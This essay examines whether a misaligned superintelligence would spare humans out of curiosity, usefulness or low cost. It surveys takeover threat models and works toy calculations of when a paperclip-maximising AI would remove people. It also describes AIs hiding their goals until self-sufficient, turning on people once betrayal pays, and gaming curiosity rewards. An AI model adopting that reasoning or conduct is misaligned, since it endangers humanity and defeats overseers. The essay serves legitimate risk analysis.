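# Would a superintelligence spare humanity because people are interesting, useful or cheap to keep?

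## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, including planning and engineering. None exists yet. Much of the research on the danger of building one concerns alignment, the work of getting an AI to want what its makers intend, because an AI that slipped out of human control without caring about people might well cause all their deaths. Many people doubt that last step. They expect a superintelligence to let humanity live for reasons of its own, whether or not anyone had managed to make it kind. They usually make one of these claims:

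1. People are interesting. A mind that powerful would be curious, and would rather have a living civilisation to study than an empty planet. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber have both argued along these lines.

2. People are useful. A superintelligence would do better by trading with people than by destroying them. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, points out that even ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, and that humans don't hire them because nobody can talk to them. An AI could talk to us.

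3. People are cheap to keep. Space holds so much more matter and energy than Earth that leaving one planet alone would cost next to nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rejects the claim in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, calls it standard among "effective accelerationists", a movement that wants AI development to go faster.

If any of these three reasons is right, people survive even if nobody learns to make an AI care about them. A company could get its AI's goals badly wrong and permanently lose control of it without causing human extinction, which would considerably weaken the case for slowing down AI development. If all three are wrong, survival depends on something less reliable, such as the AI caring about people at least a little.

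### Takeover and goals

The claims matter most after a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from Redwood Research, defines takeover slightly more narrowly, excluding power that an AI acquires by paying or trading with humans, provided the AI largely keeps its side of the deals.

What an AI does with that control depends on what it wants. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, describes final goals as an agent's reason for being and says the agent fits everything else it does to them. The usefulness claim gives an AI only an instrumental reason to keep people, which lasts as long as people remain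 the best means to its goals. The interest claim could rest on either kind of goal, since an agent might value knowledge for its own sake or only for its uses.

Most of the debate starts from the premise that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Nick Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). In his deliberately silly examples, a highly intelligent AI could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi indefinitely, or making as many paperclips as possible.

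"Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and doesn't include moral insight. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way unless it falls on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, and Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but the man could still plan around his preference with great skill. For the same reason, a very clever mind might not discover morality and act on it, contrary to what some people expect. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, an agent could be a superb planner without being able to grasp them.

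Bostrom grants that a very dim system could not hold very complex motives, and that a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how easy it is in practice to give an AI a chosen goal. The thesis therefore removes one argument for expecting a superintelligence to care about people, that anything so intelligent is bound to be curious or benevolent, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be indifferent to them. The philosopher Christian Tarsney keeps to this modest reading in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), where he takes the thesis to mean that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it has any particular final goal, human welfare included.

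*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes even this, calling the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it separates intelligence from values altogether. The paper argues that an evolved creature learns what it needs to learn to survive and flourish, so its intelligence comes with values built in. That seems right about animals, but it does little to support the three claims, because a creature with built-in values may still kill others, as wolves kill deer.

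If the aim is to predict what real systems will do, doubts about whether an AI with no concern for people is likely seem to me more serious than doubts about whether it is possible. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) grants that the goals an AI picks up in training may misfire in new surroundings, but finds no known case close to what a catastrophe would require, and notes that many of the known cases involve very simple systems. If that is a good guide to superintelligence, an AI with no concern for people is improbable, and the three claims matter less because they apply only if one arises anyway.

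### Hostility, indifference and care

A hostile AI wants people to be harmed and will give something up to make that happen. An indifferent AI gives no weight to what happens to them. An AI that cares about people gives what happens to them some weight for its own sake, though possibly very little.

The main argument for extinction requires only that AIs be indifferent to people, not hostile as films tend to show them. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, also treats hostility as the smaller danger. He guesses that, if AIs take over, an active wish to kill people or do something equally bad to them adds perhaps an 8% chance of mass death, compared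 with about 25% for deaths from the AIs' industrial expansion. He describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

An indifferent agent can still cause harm. Someone indifferent to the moss on a roof has no wish to destroy it, but won't save it when the roof needs replacing.

An AI that is indifferent to people might still spare them. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) defines a misaligned AI as one that puts zero weight on human welfare, then builds a model in which it still leaves people alive. In the model, people's output is valuable to the AI, and a patient AI gets more of it over the years by taking a share than by taking everything at once. Thompson compares this AI to a rational autocrat who taxes his subjects, and adds that the same logic applies to a rational slave-owner.

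### Being spared and living well

Sparing people means leaving them alive, whatever the reason and whatever their lives are like. This is a much weaker condition than flourishing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which humans remain numerous and materially prosperous but have lost any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it. Heavy reliance on machines or a temporary loss of control would not be enough to fit that description.

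*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises 2024 work by the philosopher Adam Bales, which separates several ways humanity could end up in that position. AI systems might rule over people directly (domination), weaken people's ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or become the ones who decide humanity's future (disenfranchisement). None of these requires anyone to die. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) nonetheless finds it particularly plausible that a takeover would be an ethical catastrophe if it took away humanity's control over its own future.

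An AI could also spare people in worse ways. Redwood Research points out that an AI with only a weak wish to keep people alive might boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Greenblatt counts a scan as survival if the person agrees to it or would be content with it on reflection, and as death otherwise. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that values its history and keeps human brains in amber, or a digital file of how our atoms were arranged. Keeping such a file would not count as sparing us, because a file that nobody runs is not a living person.

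### A test for the three claims

It helps to put the considerations in one unit. The test below is this text's own bookkeeping and not a result from the literature. Suppose an AI can either leave people alive or take some course that they would not survive, and score everything by how far it advances the AI's own final goals:

- V is what the AI gains from living people, through interest, use, care, or a reward that someone else offers for their survival.
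- K is what it would cost to remove people and take their resources.
- A is what those resources would yield in their best other use, including any time saved by not having to work around people.
- R is the expected loss from the danger people pose, for instance by building a rival superintelligence.

Leaving people alive is worth V − R to the AI, and removing them is worth A − K. It spares them if the first figure is larger, which rearranges to

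$$V + K > A + R$$

Economists would call A an opportunity cost, the value an agent gives up by not putting a resource to its best other use. A and R also match a footnote in which Bostrom observes that humans might be threats and certainly are physical resources. An AI could "remove" people without intending to kill them. If they die because its factories overheat the planet, K is close to zero, since the AI was going to build the factories anyway.

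How interesting or useful people are belongs in V, and how cheap they are to keep belongs in A. Suppose a paperclip-making AI expects to make a trillion paperclips from everything it can ever reach, and would lose 1,000 of them, one part in a billion, by leaving Earth to its inhabitants. Removing the inhabitants would use up the equivalent of 50 paperclips. There is a one in a hundred billion chance that people will wreck the whole enterprise, which is an expected loss of 10 paperclips. The AI gains nothing from having people around.

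| Case | V | K | A | R | V + K | A + R | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0 | 50 | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 1,010 | Removes people |
| A thousand times more to gain in space | 0 | 50 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 11,000 | Removes people |
| Earth worth very little | 0 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 50 | 40 | Spares people |
| Earth worth very little, better tools | 0 | 5 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 40 | Removes people |
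| Starting case with slight care | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,050 | 1,010 | Spares people |

In the starting case, the AI gains 960 paperclips by removing people, which is less than a billionth of its total. If space were a thousand times richer, Earth's share would shrink to one part in a trillion, but the AI could still get the same 1,000 paperclips from Earth. R would rise, because the same small chance of disaster would put more paperclips at risk.

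Being cheap to keep can save people on its own only if taking Earth would use more resources than the AI would gain. A mining company leaves thin ore in the ground for the same reason, and comes back when its machinery improves. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Soares, argues that the energy in living things is worth taking if it exceeds the energy needed to extract it, regardless of how it compares with the Sun's.

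The last row shows that when sparing people requires giving up very little, a very slight preference for doing so would be enough. But a small A does not make V positive, so the preference has to come from somewhere else. Yudkowsky makes this complaint in the MIRI essay, where he argues that an AI's wealth explains almost nothing about why it would spend resources on something, and that wanting the thing explains nearly all of it.

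### What the test assumes

The test treats the AI as a single agent, but the result can change a great deal if several AIs compete. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, notes that moving a couple of days faster gains AIs as a whole almost nothing in the long run, but could win one of them a much larger share. Even a short delay might therefore be ruinous for a competing AI, so A would be large. Thompson thinks competition helps people, because if they can move to a less greedy AI, every AI has a reason to take less. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on whether the AIs are racing for territory or competing for human output.

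It also assumes consistent goals, so that all four quantities can be measured on one scale. Christiano suspects that most minds don't have very coherent or simple preferences, and he thinks there are many plausible ways for an AI to end up caring slightly, for better or worse, about the civilisation that made it. Inconsistent goals can also harm people. Redwood Research raises the possibility of an AI that cares very slightly about keeping people alive but never gets round to it, much as human organisations rarely attend to tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even when these would take few resources.

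Finally, the AI must have a free choice. It does not have one while governments can still punish it or it needs people to run its power stations, so its good behaviour at that stage is weak evidence of how it will behave later. Bostrom warns that an AI which cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal would turn on people as soon as it expected to do better by destroying them. Better technology also lowers K and whatever part of V came from human labour, though it may lower R as well if people become less able to threaten the AI. A reason for sparing people must therefore keep the inequality true for as long as they are to survive.

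## Keeping people because they are interesting

Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI partly on the idea that a superintelligence would keep people because they are interesting. In a public audio talk in July 2023, he said that the safest AI to build would be "maximally curious" and would seek the truth. Rachel Shin (2023) reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* that he expected a superintelligence to find humanity much more interesting than its absence, because all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together are probably less interesting than people. He preferred building a curious AI to programming morality into one, because somebody would have to choose whose morality to use.

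The plan works only if someone can make an AI curious in the right way. So it is partly an alignment proposal, with curiosity as the goal instead of care for people.

In February 2026 Musk gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a longer argument. He said that an AI that wants to understand the universe would want more intelligence to exist, and more kinds of it, because understanding requires minds. It would also want to know what becomes of humanity, and would learn little about that if it killed everyone. Patel objected that humans are also trying to understand the universe, yet they aren't helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. He thought that an AI with the right values would go further and help human civilisation expand, but said that these were only probabilities.

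Musk has compared people to chimpanzees more than once. In July 2026 he told The Economist that people were unlikely to be in charge in ten years and might be to AI what chimpanzees are to humans, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass human intelligence in 5 years*. In an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast that October, he said that humans don't usually go out of their way to interfere with chimpanzees in the forest, so AI might have little interest in ruling people. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), reports that he again put his hopes in curiosity, suggesting that a curious AI might prefer to see humanity keep developing and reach other planets. Elsewhere in the conversation he was less confident, saying "I hope the AI is nice to us" once digital intelligence vastly outweighs the biological kind, according to Semana's *Elon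 Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial*.

The comparison with chimpanzees gives little support to the idea that curiosity would protect humans. Chimpanzees in a remote forest are safe because nobody wants the forest, and those in a reserve are safe because some people care about them enough to pay for wardens. Out of curiosity, people have put chimpanzees in laboratories and, in 1961, sent them into space. Musk himself used the comparison as a warning in an older interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, saying that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed them all into very small habitats.

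Jürgen Schmidhuber has a more developed theory of curiosity, and his forecast is less comforting. In *Falling Walls*, his 2017 essay for Scientific American, he expects some AIs to remain fascinated with life, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", but most to be more interested in the opportunities in space. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, that AIs would at first want to understand life and their own origins in human civilisation. Once they did, they would lose interest, as anyone does in a thing they understand, and find other AIs the best source of new information. He doesn't regard this as a tragedy, and thinks humans were never going to be the last step in the universe's growth towards complexity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares nevertheless describe him as arguing that AI would by default be fascinated by humans and protective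 of them.

### Whether a superintelligence would be curious

An agent can seek information because the information is useful or because it enjoys finding things out. Decision theorists measure the usefulness by asking how much better the agent expects to do if it can learn something before it chooses:

$$\text{value of information} = E\big[\text{payoff of the best choice after learning}\big] - \text{expected payoff of the best choice now}$$

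Suppose a paperclip-making AI must pick one of two mines. The first will certainly yield enough metal for 100 paperclips. The second has a 50% chance of yielding enough for 180 and a 50% chance of yielding nothing, for an average of 90. With no more information, the AI should pick the first mine. If it could survey the second mine before choosing, it would get 180 half the time and fall back on 100 the other half, for an average of 140. The AI should therefore be willing to give up anything less than 40 paperclips for the survey. A second survey of the same mine would be worth nothing, because the AI would already know what the mine yields.

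An AI like this could do a lot of science without enjoying any of it. It would study people closely as long as the results might change its plans, for instance if it needed to know whether they could shut it down. After that, it would have no reason to keep studying them.

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we should expect an AI, by default, to seek information without taking joy in discovery. They grant that no agent could do well without investigating things, but the joy humans take in finding things out is only one way to get an agent to investigate.

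One objection is that curiosity often brings benefits nobody could have calculated, as when someone digs in an odd patch of ground for no good reason and finds buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI could notice how often such hunches had succeeded and adopt a policy of checking odd patches of ground whenever that took little effort. It could also adjust the policy faster than evolution adjusts instincts. Human curiosity, for example, took shape long before modern science, and students who like stories about Thor are often bored by the mathematics of lightning.

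An AI without the emotion of curiosity would also have no reason to add it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It could correctly predict that it would enjoy being curious and would never want to change back. But it could also predict that it would then use some resources for enjoyment instead of cubes, so it would leave itself as it was. They compare the change to taking a pill that makes you love opening car doors. You already open car doors when you want to get into a car, and the pill wouldn't make you any better at errands like buying groceries.

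Their example is an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. With a billion galaxies to use, it might devote one galaxy and a million years to trying every plausible recipe, then make the best one everywhere else until the end of time. This exploration would be very long by human standards, but it would still end, and an AI with no dislike of repetition wouldn't miss it.

The argument is weaker as a prediction about AIs that people actually train. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but they came to value discovery for its own sake because it had been useful, so a means can turn into an end. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the same could happen to large language models. They consider pure calculation the most likely outcome but not a guaranteed one, and are more confident that an AI's drives wouldn't match the human form of curiosity. They also suggest that an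 AI that starts with a curiosity drive might replace it with something more efficient. That fits poorly with their story about the cubes, since an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would expect less of it after the change. They allow for this in a note, where they say the pressure towards efficiency applies to AIs that don't already prefer to explore in an emotional way.

Schmidhuber partly agrees with them. He told Lex Fridman that a general problem-solver should explore as a by-product of searching for solutions, and that evolution seems to have wired curiosity into humans because it was such a successful shortcut. But he draws a different practical lesson, and has been deliberately building curiosity into machines since 1990. If the developers of a superintelligence did the same, it would matter much less whether it would be curious by default.

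Developers would then have to give the AI the right kind of curiosity. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander replied to Musk that developers shape an AI by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, and that many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. An AI might uncover lost Mayan cities and send probes to Neptune's moons, passing every test of curiosity, because it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could reach that goal by emptying the solar system, so that there were no atoms left to locate. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate what it was studying.

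### What a curious AI would look for

If developers built an AI that wanted to discover things, how it treated people would depend on what counts as a discovery. Several researchers have written definitions precise enough to check.

Schmidhuber's definition rests on data compression. If an observer has found a pattern in some data, it can store the data in fewer bits, because it can record the pattern and leave out whatever the pattern predicts. He describes the history of physics this way. Newton's law of gravity let people predict a vast range of observations from one short rule, and Einstein's theory accounted for the deviations that were left over. Schmidhuber's artificial scientists earn a reward for each such improvement:

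$$r = C_{\text{before}}(h) - C_{\text{after}}(h)$$

Here h is everything the agent has observed so far, and C is the number of bits it needs to encode h with its understanding at the time. The reward, which Schmidhuber calls compression progress, is how many fewer bits the agent needs for the same h after learning than before.

Suppose a video of falling apples initially takes 1,000,000 bits to encode. An agent that works out how falling objects accelerate might compress it to 300,000 bits and earn a reward of 700,000. If it watches the video again and learns nothing more, it earns zero. Television static also earns zero, because a million bits of static still take about a million bits to encode, however long the agent studies them. The agent therefore has no incentive to keep studying what it already understands or what it can never understand. This describes a scientist fairly well, and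 people seem like excellent material for a scientist to study because they are complicated but full of patterns.

Yudkowsky gave Schmidhuber a counterexample after a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. He and Soares retell it in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, also from their online supplement. The AI could build devices that produce complicated observations from a simple starting point and then reveal that starting point. One such device is a pseudo-random generator, a short program that expands a small number, called a seed, into a long string with no visible pattern.

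Suppose a device takes a 256-bit seed that the AI hasn't seen and prints a million bits. The AI can't find a pattern, so storing the string takes 1,000,000 bits. The device then reveals the seed. If the generator takes 2,000 bits to write down, the AI can replace the string with 2,256 bits, and its reward is the 997,744 bits it saves. The next device can use the same generator with a new seed. The AI already knows the generator, so it needs only another 256 bits, and its reward rises to 999,744. It can repeat this for as long as it has new seeds and electricity.

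People would struggle to compete with computers that print pseudo-random bits. If eight billion people talked to the AI day and night, and each gave it 40 bits of compression progress every second, they would provide 320 billion bits a second. About 320 ordinary computers could match that if each printed a billion pseudo-random bits a second. Human bodies hold far more information than human talk does, but the AI could also build far more than 320 computers.

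The trick relies on the AI having limited computing power. An agent that could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds would identify the right one soon after the device started printing and would gain almost nothing from the announcement, but no physically realistic AI could do that. Designers might refuse to reward patterns that the AI had planted for itself. It is much less clear whether such a rule would hold up against a superintelligence looking for ways around it. Alexander suspects that for most formal definitions of curiosity, something very boring to people would score higher than anything they find interesting.

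Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter offered a definition that stands up better in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013). Their agent holds a list of hypotheses about how the world works and gives each a probability. Its only aim is to change those probabilities by learning. If an observation moves the probability of hypothesis i from p to p′, the agent gains

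$$\sum_i p'_i \log_2 \frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

bits of information. An observation that settles a question between two equally likely hypotheses is worth one bit. Tossing a coin that the agent knows to be fair is worth nothing, because the result doesn't change its mind about anything. Printing from a seed would be a poor source of reward for this agent. If all 2²⁵⁶ seeds are equally likely, it can expect to learn at most 256 bits by finding out which one the device used, however long the printout.

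The agent is an idealisation that would need unlimited computing power, so nobody could build it exactly. Orseau and his colleagues show that it avoids actions that lead to traps it cannot escape, because being trapped would end its learning. This property helps Musk's case, because it gives such an agent a reason to be careful about destroying things permanently.

Real curious agents have been much cruder. Many of them earn a reward whenever they fail to predict what they will see next, since surprise is often a sign that there is something to learn. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, mostly video games, and many of the agents learned to play well. The researchers then put a television in a maze and let agents switch it to a random channel. The screen never became predictable,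 and the agents took much longer to learn the maze. This failure is known as the noisy TV problem.

Researchers have since found several ways to reduce agents' attraction to random noise. Later in 2018, Burda and other colleagues tried random network distillation, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar screens rather than for failing to predict the next one. It beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, a game that had defeated most earlier agents. The agent still behaved oddly at times, jumping back and forth over a deadly skull when it had run out of other things to do. In 2019 Deepak Pathak, Dhiraj Gandhi and Abhinav Gupta trained several predictors at once and rewarded the agent where they disagreed. After enough exposure to static, the predictors all settle on the same average guess, so the reward fades. Augustine Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2022) had their agent estimate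 how much of its prediction error was due to chance and subtract that part from the reward.

So the noisy TV doesn't prove that curiosity in machines is hopeless. These were also small systems playing games, and a superintelligence might have quite different tastes. What they do illustrate is how much the choice of definition matters:

| What earns the reward | A million bits of static | A device that reveals a 256-bit seed | A person the AI can already predict |
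|---|---|---|---|
| Failed predictions | High every time | High until it reveals the seed | Close to zero |
| Compression progress | Zero | About 999,744 bits per device | Zero |
| Change in beliefs (the ideal agent) | Zero, once it knows this is noise | At most 256 bits per device | Zero |

Better definitions remove the reward for static and shrink the reward for seeds, but none of them gives weight to people as such. Under all of them, a person stops being worth watching once the AI can predict what they will do. To build an AI that found people interesting the way people do, its designers would have to specify human tastes in detail. That would bring back much of the difficulty Musk hoped to avoid by not programming morality.

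### Studying people without sparing them

Alexander's main complaint is that a curious AI would be dangerous even if it found people fascinating. He says many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly as a result.

The fruit fly example supports Musk's argument slightly more than Alexander suggests. Laboratories have bred fruit flies continuously for more than a century because scientists are interested in them, so interest can keep a species going. But it does very little for the individual fly, which lives in a bottle and dies when the experiment is over.

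An AI interested in people might find their suffering more interesting than their happiness, or it might want to study both, with half the world's people living well and the other half serving as a control group. It might also lose interest in people once it had learned enough. Alexander recalls that scientists have occasionally raised colonies of very happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then gone back to measuring how long rats swim before they drown.

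Keeping a whole civilisation running is an inefficient way to learn how humans work, and Alexander thinks an AI might do better to dissect a few thousand people, work out the general principles and test them in simulations. If it only wanted to know how cities grow, the simulated citizens could be as simple as those in a computer game. He also imagines that our fingerprints turn out to be the hardest thing about us to predict, in which case the AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge because it found nothing worth studying in cooking. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals, run simulations until it had learned what it wanted about intelligent life, and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

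Some of this is comic exaggeration, but the argument doesn't depend on any one scenario being likely. An AI could find out about humans in countless ways, and most of them aren't good for the humans. Alexander says that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI so long as it wasn't the only one. He adds that the plan would be hard to reverse. If Musk built an AI that followed his orders, he could order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began cutting people open, but an AI that wanted only to satisfy its curiosity would have no reason to obey him.

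Valuing people as part of history has much the same weakness. An AI might want to preserve the story of its origins, which includes people, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it very unlikely that it would care about this in a way that required living humans. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows for exotic outcomes in which an AI occasionally runs copies of people under controlled conditions, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't count most of those as happy endings. Human historians aren't an encouraging precedent either, since they treasure the Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England, but don't need the villagers it recorded to be alive to do their work.

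Patel raised a related problem, suggesting to Musk that an AI might be able to make something more interesting than people out of the same material. Musk answered that we are at least more interesting than rocks. Rocks are the wrong comparison, because a curious AI that took over the Earth could fill it with new kinds of minds, or with experiments nobody has thought of yet, and people would have to be more interesting than all of those.

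### Data that an AI could not replace

Musk gave a better answer later in the same conversation. He said that eliminating humanity would free up enough material for only a tiny number of additional robots, and that the AI would lose the information associated with humanity and any chance to see how humanity might develop. He argued that variety matters as well as quantity, because an AI would learn almost nothing from another batch of identical robots.

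The strongest argument for keeping people out of interest is that the information lost with them couldn't be recovered. Life on Earth is the result of about four billion years of evolution, and much of human history exists only in people's memories, habits and bodies. An AI that deleted the output of a pseudo-random generator could reproduce it from the same seed, but it couldn't reproduce Earth's history, because it wouldn't know the exact starting conditions and a new planet with new life would develop differently. Since the AI can't tell in advance which questions will matter to it later, it has a reason not to destroy the only source of the answers.

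To be worth keeping as a source of data, something must be informative as well as irreplaceable. Every sand dune on Mars has a shape that will never occur again, but nobody expects a superintelligence to preserve all of them. People are probably informative enough, since they are the only known technological civilisation.

The argument also applies to an AI that doesn't enjoy discovery. The paperclip-making AI from the earlier example would spare people only if they were worth more than 960 paperclips to it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it will someday face a question it can answer only with information about humanity, such as how evolved minds elsewhere in the universe are likely to behave, and that the answer would be worth a million paperclips. The information is then worth 10,000 paperclips on average, more than ten times what is needed. Taken at face value, this calculation implies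 that the AI should leave people alone.

However, the superintelligence needs only the information. If it could scan people's brains, sequence their genes and copy their libraries, living people would be worth only what the records missed. If the records kept 95% of the value, living people would be worth the other 5% of the 10,000 paperclips, or 500, and they would not survive. With these figures, people would be worth keeping only if the records missed more than 9.6% of the value. Nobody knows how good a superintelligence's records would be, but it would have good reason to improve them and could take its time.

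The AI could also keep a small living sample. Enlarging the sample soon adds little to what it can show about human beings in general. A random sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate the share of people who have some trait to within about one percentage point, 95% of the time. An AI that kept 10,000 people out of eight billion would let 799,999 in every 800,000 die. The sample would miss what is found only among the people left out, including their private memories and languages that only a few hundred people speak, but a scan could record such things.

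The second half of Musk's answer is better than the first, because an AI that wants to know what eight billion people will do over the next thousand years can't find out from a record of what they have already done or from a small sample of them. It would also have some reason to treat them well, or at least to leave them alone, because if it interfered constantly it would mainly see the effects of its own interference. Biologists studying wild animals try to keep out of the way for the same reason.

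The AI might prefer to simulate humanity's future from its records. A defender of Musk's view can reply that a simulation only works out what the AI's model implies, and that real people might surprise it. This is a good reply while the model is poor, but the surprises become rarer as the model improves. The AI can also simulate thousands of futures under different conditions, whereas the real Earth provides only one. A detailed enough simulation might contain conscious people, but they would live in whatever conditions the AI wanted to study.

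The argument protects living people only while the AI expects to learn from watching them, can't learn the same things with fewer resources from copies or a sample of people, and values that knowledge more than anything else it could do with the planet. All three conditions could hold soon after an AI takes control, when it knows relatively little. Keeping people alive for a while might then seem sensible even to an AI that doesn't care about them.

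An AI's interest in people would become a weaker reason to keep them over time, because the Earth's material would stay useful while fewer questions about people remained unanswered. Suppose that living people start out worth 10,000 paperclips to the AI because it can't record them well, and that this value halves every century as the AI learns about them. It would fall below 960 after about 340 years. A slower learner might take 10,000 years, but a superintelligence could plausibly need only a few. After that, if Schmidhuber is right, it would find other AIs more interesting.

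## Keeping people because they are useful

A superintelligence might keep people because it couldn't run its own power stations and chip factories without them. Or it might not need people but still gain more from trading with them than from getting rid of them. Dependence protects people only until machines can do the work, and forecasters disagree about whether that will take closer to ten years or fifty. The hope that trade would protect people even after that rests on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trading even if one is better at making everything.

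### What AI systems need people for

AI models run on chips in data centres, which need electricity from power stations that people operate and repair. According to a post on the AI Impacts blog, the graphics processors that AI companies use last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Miners dig up high-purity quartz, other workers turn it into silicon wafers, and chip factories etch circuits onto the wafers. Each step has only a few key companies, and much of what their engineers know isn't written down.

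An AI that killed everyone today would therefore probably destroy itself too. AI Impacts points out that this should matter to any AI with long-term goals, because it can't pursue them after its chips fail. An AI without long-term goals might not be deterred, but it would also have less reason to seize the world's resources.

The AI could try to learn all this work before turning on people. AI Impacts replies that the AI would have to practise, and that people would notice it running its own chip factory much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI could instead threaten or persuade the workers who already have the skills, but they are scattered across many countries and would all have to cooperate.

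Companies may weaken these obstacles by openly giving an AI work it would otherwise have to do in secret. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own work as soon as AIs can handle it, because that would be faster and cheaper. An AI could then acquire robots, factories and practice with everyone's approval, and it would only have to deceive people about its goals.

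### When machines could manage alone

In January 2026, Cotra proposed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that forecasters watch for a self-sufficient AI population, meaning a set of AIs, with all the mines, factories, power stations and robots they need, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thought this might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, has an even faster timeline in one of its two endings, where the AI kills people in 2030 after building up a robot economy.

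The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects self-sufficient AI to take much longer. In his debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), he gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median guess was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never arrives at 10 or 20%.

Lee's main reason is that physical machines take a long time to spread even when they work. Six years earlier he had written about small delivery robots that seemed about to appear everywhere, and they still hadn't. Humanoid robots also break down. If an elbow motor wears out after a week, the robot may cost more to maintain than it earns, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals from cuts. He also suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

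Cotra answered that robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies, and that AI is improving the brains quickly. Companies would have good commercial reasons to train AIs on the unwritten skills of chip workers. A sufficiently capable AI might also start from textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

Even with much better AI, somebody has to build the robots' bodies. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible, if robots become good enough at the end of 2027 for demand to soar. The tightest limit would be the supply of precision gears for the robots' joints.

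Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them. If the number is 30 million and each robot replaces one worker, factories making 3 million robots a year would take ten years to replace them all, and factories making 10 million would take three. A robot that worked day and night could replace about four people on 40-hour weeks, if it didn't spend too much time being repaired. Cotra's figure of ten years therefore looks fast but not absurd, provided that the robots become good enough soon, which is mostly what Lee doubts.

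After that, growth could be very quick. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government records of what industries buy from each other to work out how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself. He found that its physical output could double about once a year, though growth would be slower for the first few years because the world would start with so few robots and machine tools.

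Binder also considers what happens if machines can't do everything. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before there were too few workers. If production doubled every year, that would take a little over four years. People could be in great demand shortly before they were no longer needed, so a boom in jobs wouldn't be good evidence that the need would last.

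### How many people the need protects

Thirty million people would be less than 0.4% of the eight billion alive. For now, an AI couldn't safely kill the rest, because chip engineers rely on farmers, doctors and bus drivers, and would presumably stop working if everyone they knew were dying. But the number of people the AI needs could fall a long way before it reaches zero.

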